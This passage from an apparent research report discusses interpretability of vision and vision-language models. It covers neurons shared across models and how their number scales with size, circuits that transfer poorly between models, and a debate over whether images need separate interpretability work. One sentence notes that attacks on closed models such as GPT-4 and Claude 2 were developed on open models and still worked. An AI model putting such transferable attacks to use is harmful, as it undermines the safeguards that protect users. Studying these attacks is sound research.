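The researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts in a set of images, such as contours, noses and the colour red. They also used the matches to control a generator trained on cats. When they adjusted its input until its matched neurons responded the way another model's neurons did to photographs of dogs, it generated cats in the dogs' poses.

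Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested whether this sharing persists in larger models. They matched diffusion transformers with image encoders of up to 5 billion parameters and found that the number of shared neurons followed

$$|R|=c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. With $\alpha=0.6$, a fifteenfold increase in size gives about five times as many shared neurons, but their share of all neurons falls by about two thirds. Untrained networks produced very few matches, which suggests that training creates the shared neurons.

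This makes it likely that closed models contain many of the same basic visual features. It gives less reason to expect that studying a small open model will explain most of a large closed one, because a growing majority of neurons have no match. Some of those neurons might still represent shared features in different combinations, which a comparison of single neurons would miss. Two neurons that respond to the same thing may also compute their responses differently.

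Circuits seem to transfer less well than features. Qwen2-VL's vision encoder supplies a strong signal about the order of objects, whereas Pixtral's language model apparently has to compute the order. A small diffusion transformer learned different circuits for spatial relations when researchers trained it with a different text encoder. If open models differ this much, researchers can treat a circuit found in one only as a hypothesis about how a closed model works.

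Researchers can test some of these hypotheses from outputs. If a closed VLM uses position IDs as Qwen2-VL does, it should confuse objects more often when they share colours and shapes. Finding this would support the hypothesis, but other mechanisms could cause the same errors. The evidence that open and closed models share weaknesses is stronger for language models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and worked without access to the closed models' internals.

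Only the developers of closed models could provide direct evidence about them. OpenAI's study of CLIP's neurons and Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 both concern models with public weights, so they don't provide that evidence for the two companies' closed models.

Interpretability researchers have also tended to study models well behind the best available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. The team suspects engineering difficulties were part of the reason, since more capable open models existed. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have changed since.

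### Whether vision needs research of its own

Researchers disagree about whether images deserve a separate interpretability effort. Sceptics agree that it is sensible to check that methods work on images, but they don't see why it should be a priority. They think the main obstacle is that nobody has yet shown that mechanistic interpretability is useful for a practical task in any domain, and that extending it to more kinds of model won't help much until somebody does. They also think a method that works on text may well work on images with little change.

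Supporters point out that the leading models handle images, so methods limited to text will leave part of them unexplained. Some also think progress is easier with images. An image generator can be far smaller than a comparably impressive language model. The right output is sometimes known exactly. For example, an image autoencoder should return the picture it received, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word of an essay. Images may also contain many useful features that people have no words for, and learning to handle those might make researchers less inclined to force a language model's features into familiar categories.

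Interpretability methods developed for text models seem to carry over to images. Activation patching needed better image pairs, and transcoders for FLUX.1 had to account for the denoising step, but both worked on the same principles as in text. The attribution graphs for FLUX.1 predicted the effects of removing single features about as well as a language model's graphs had. But understanding models that people use to read X-rays or draw pictures still requires experiments on images. Text research would not have revealed that Qwen2-VL stores the order of objects partly in the background of the picture, or that Stable Diffusion determines composition before style.
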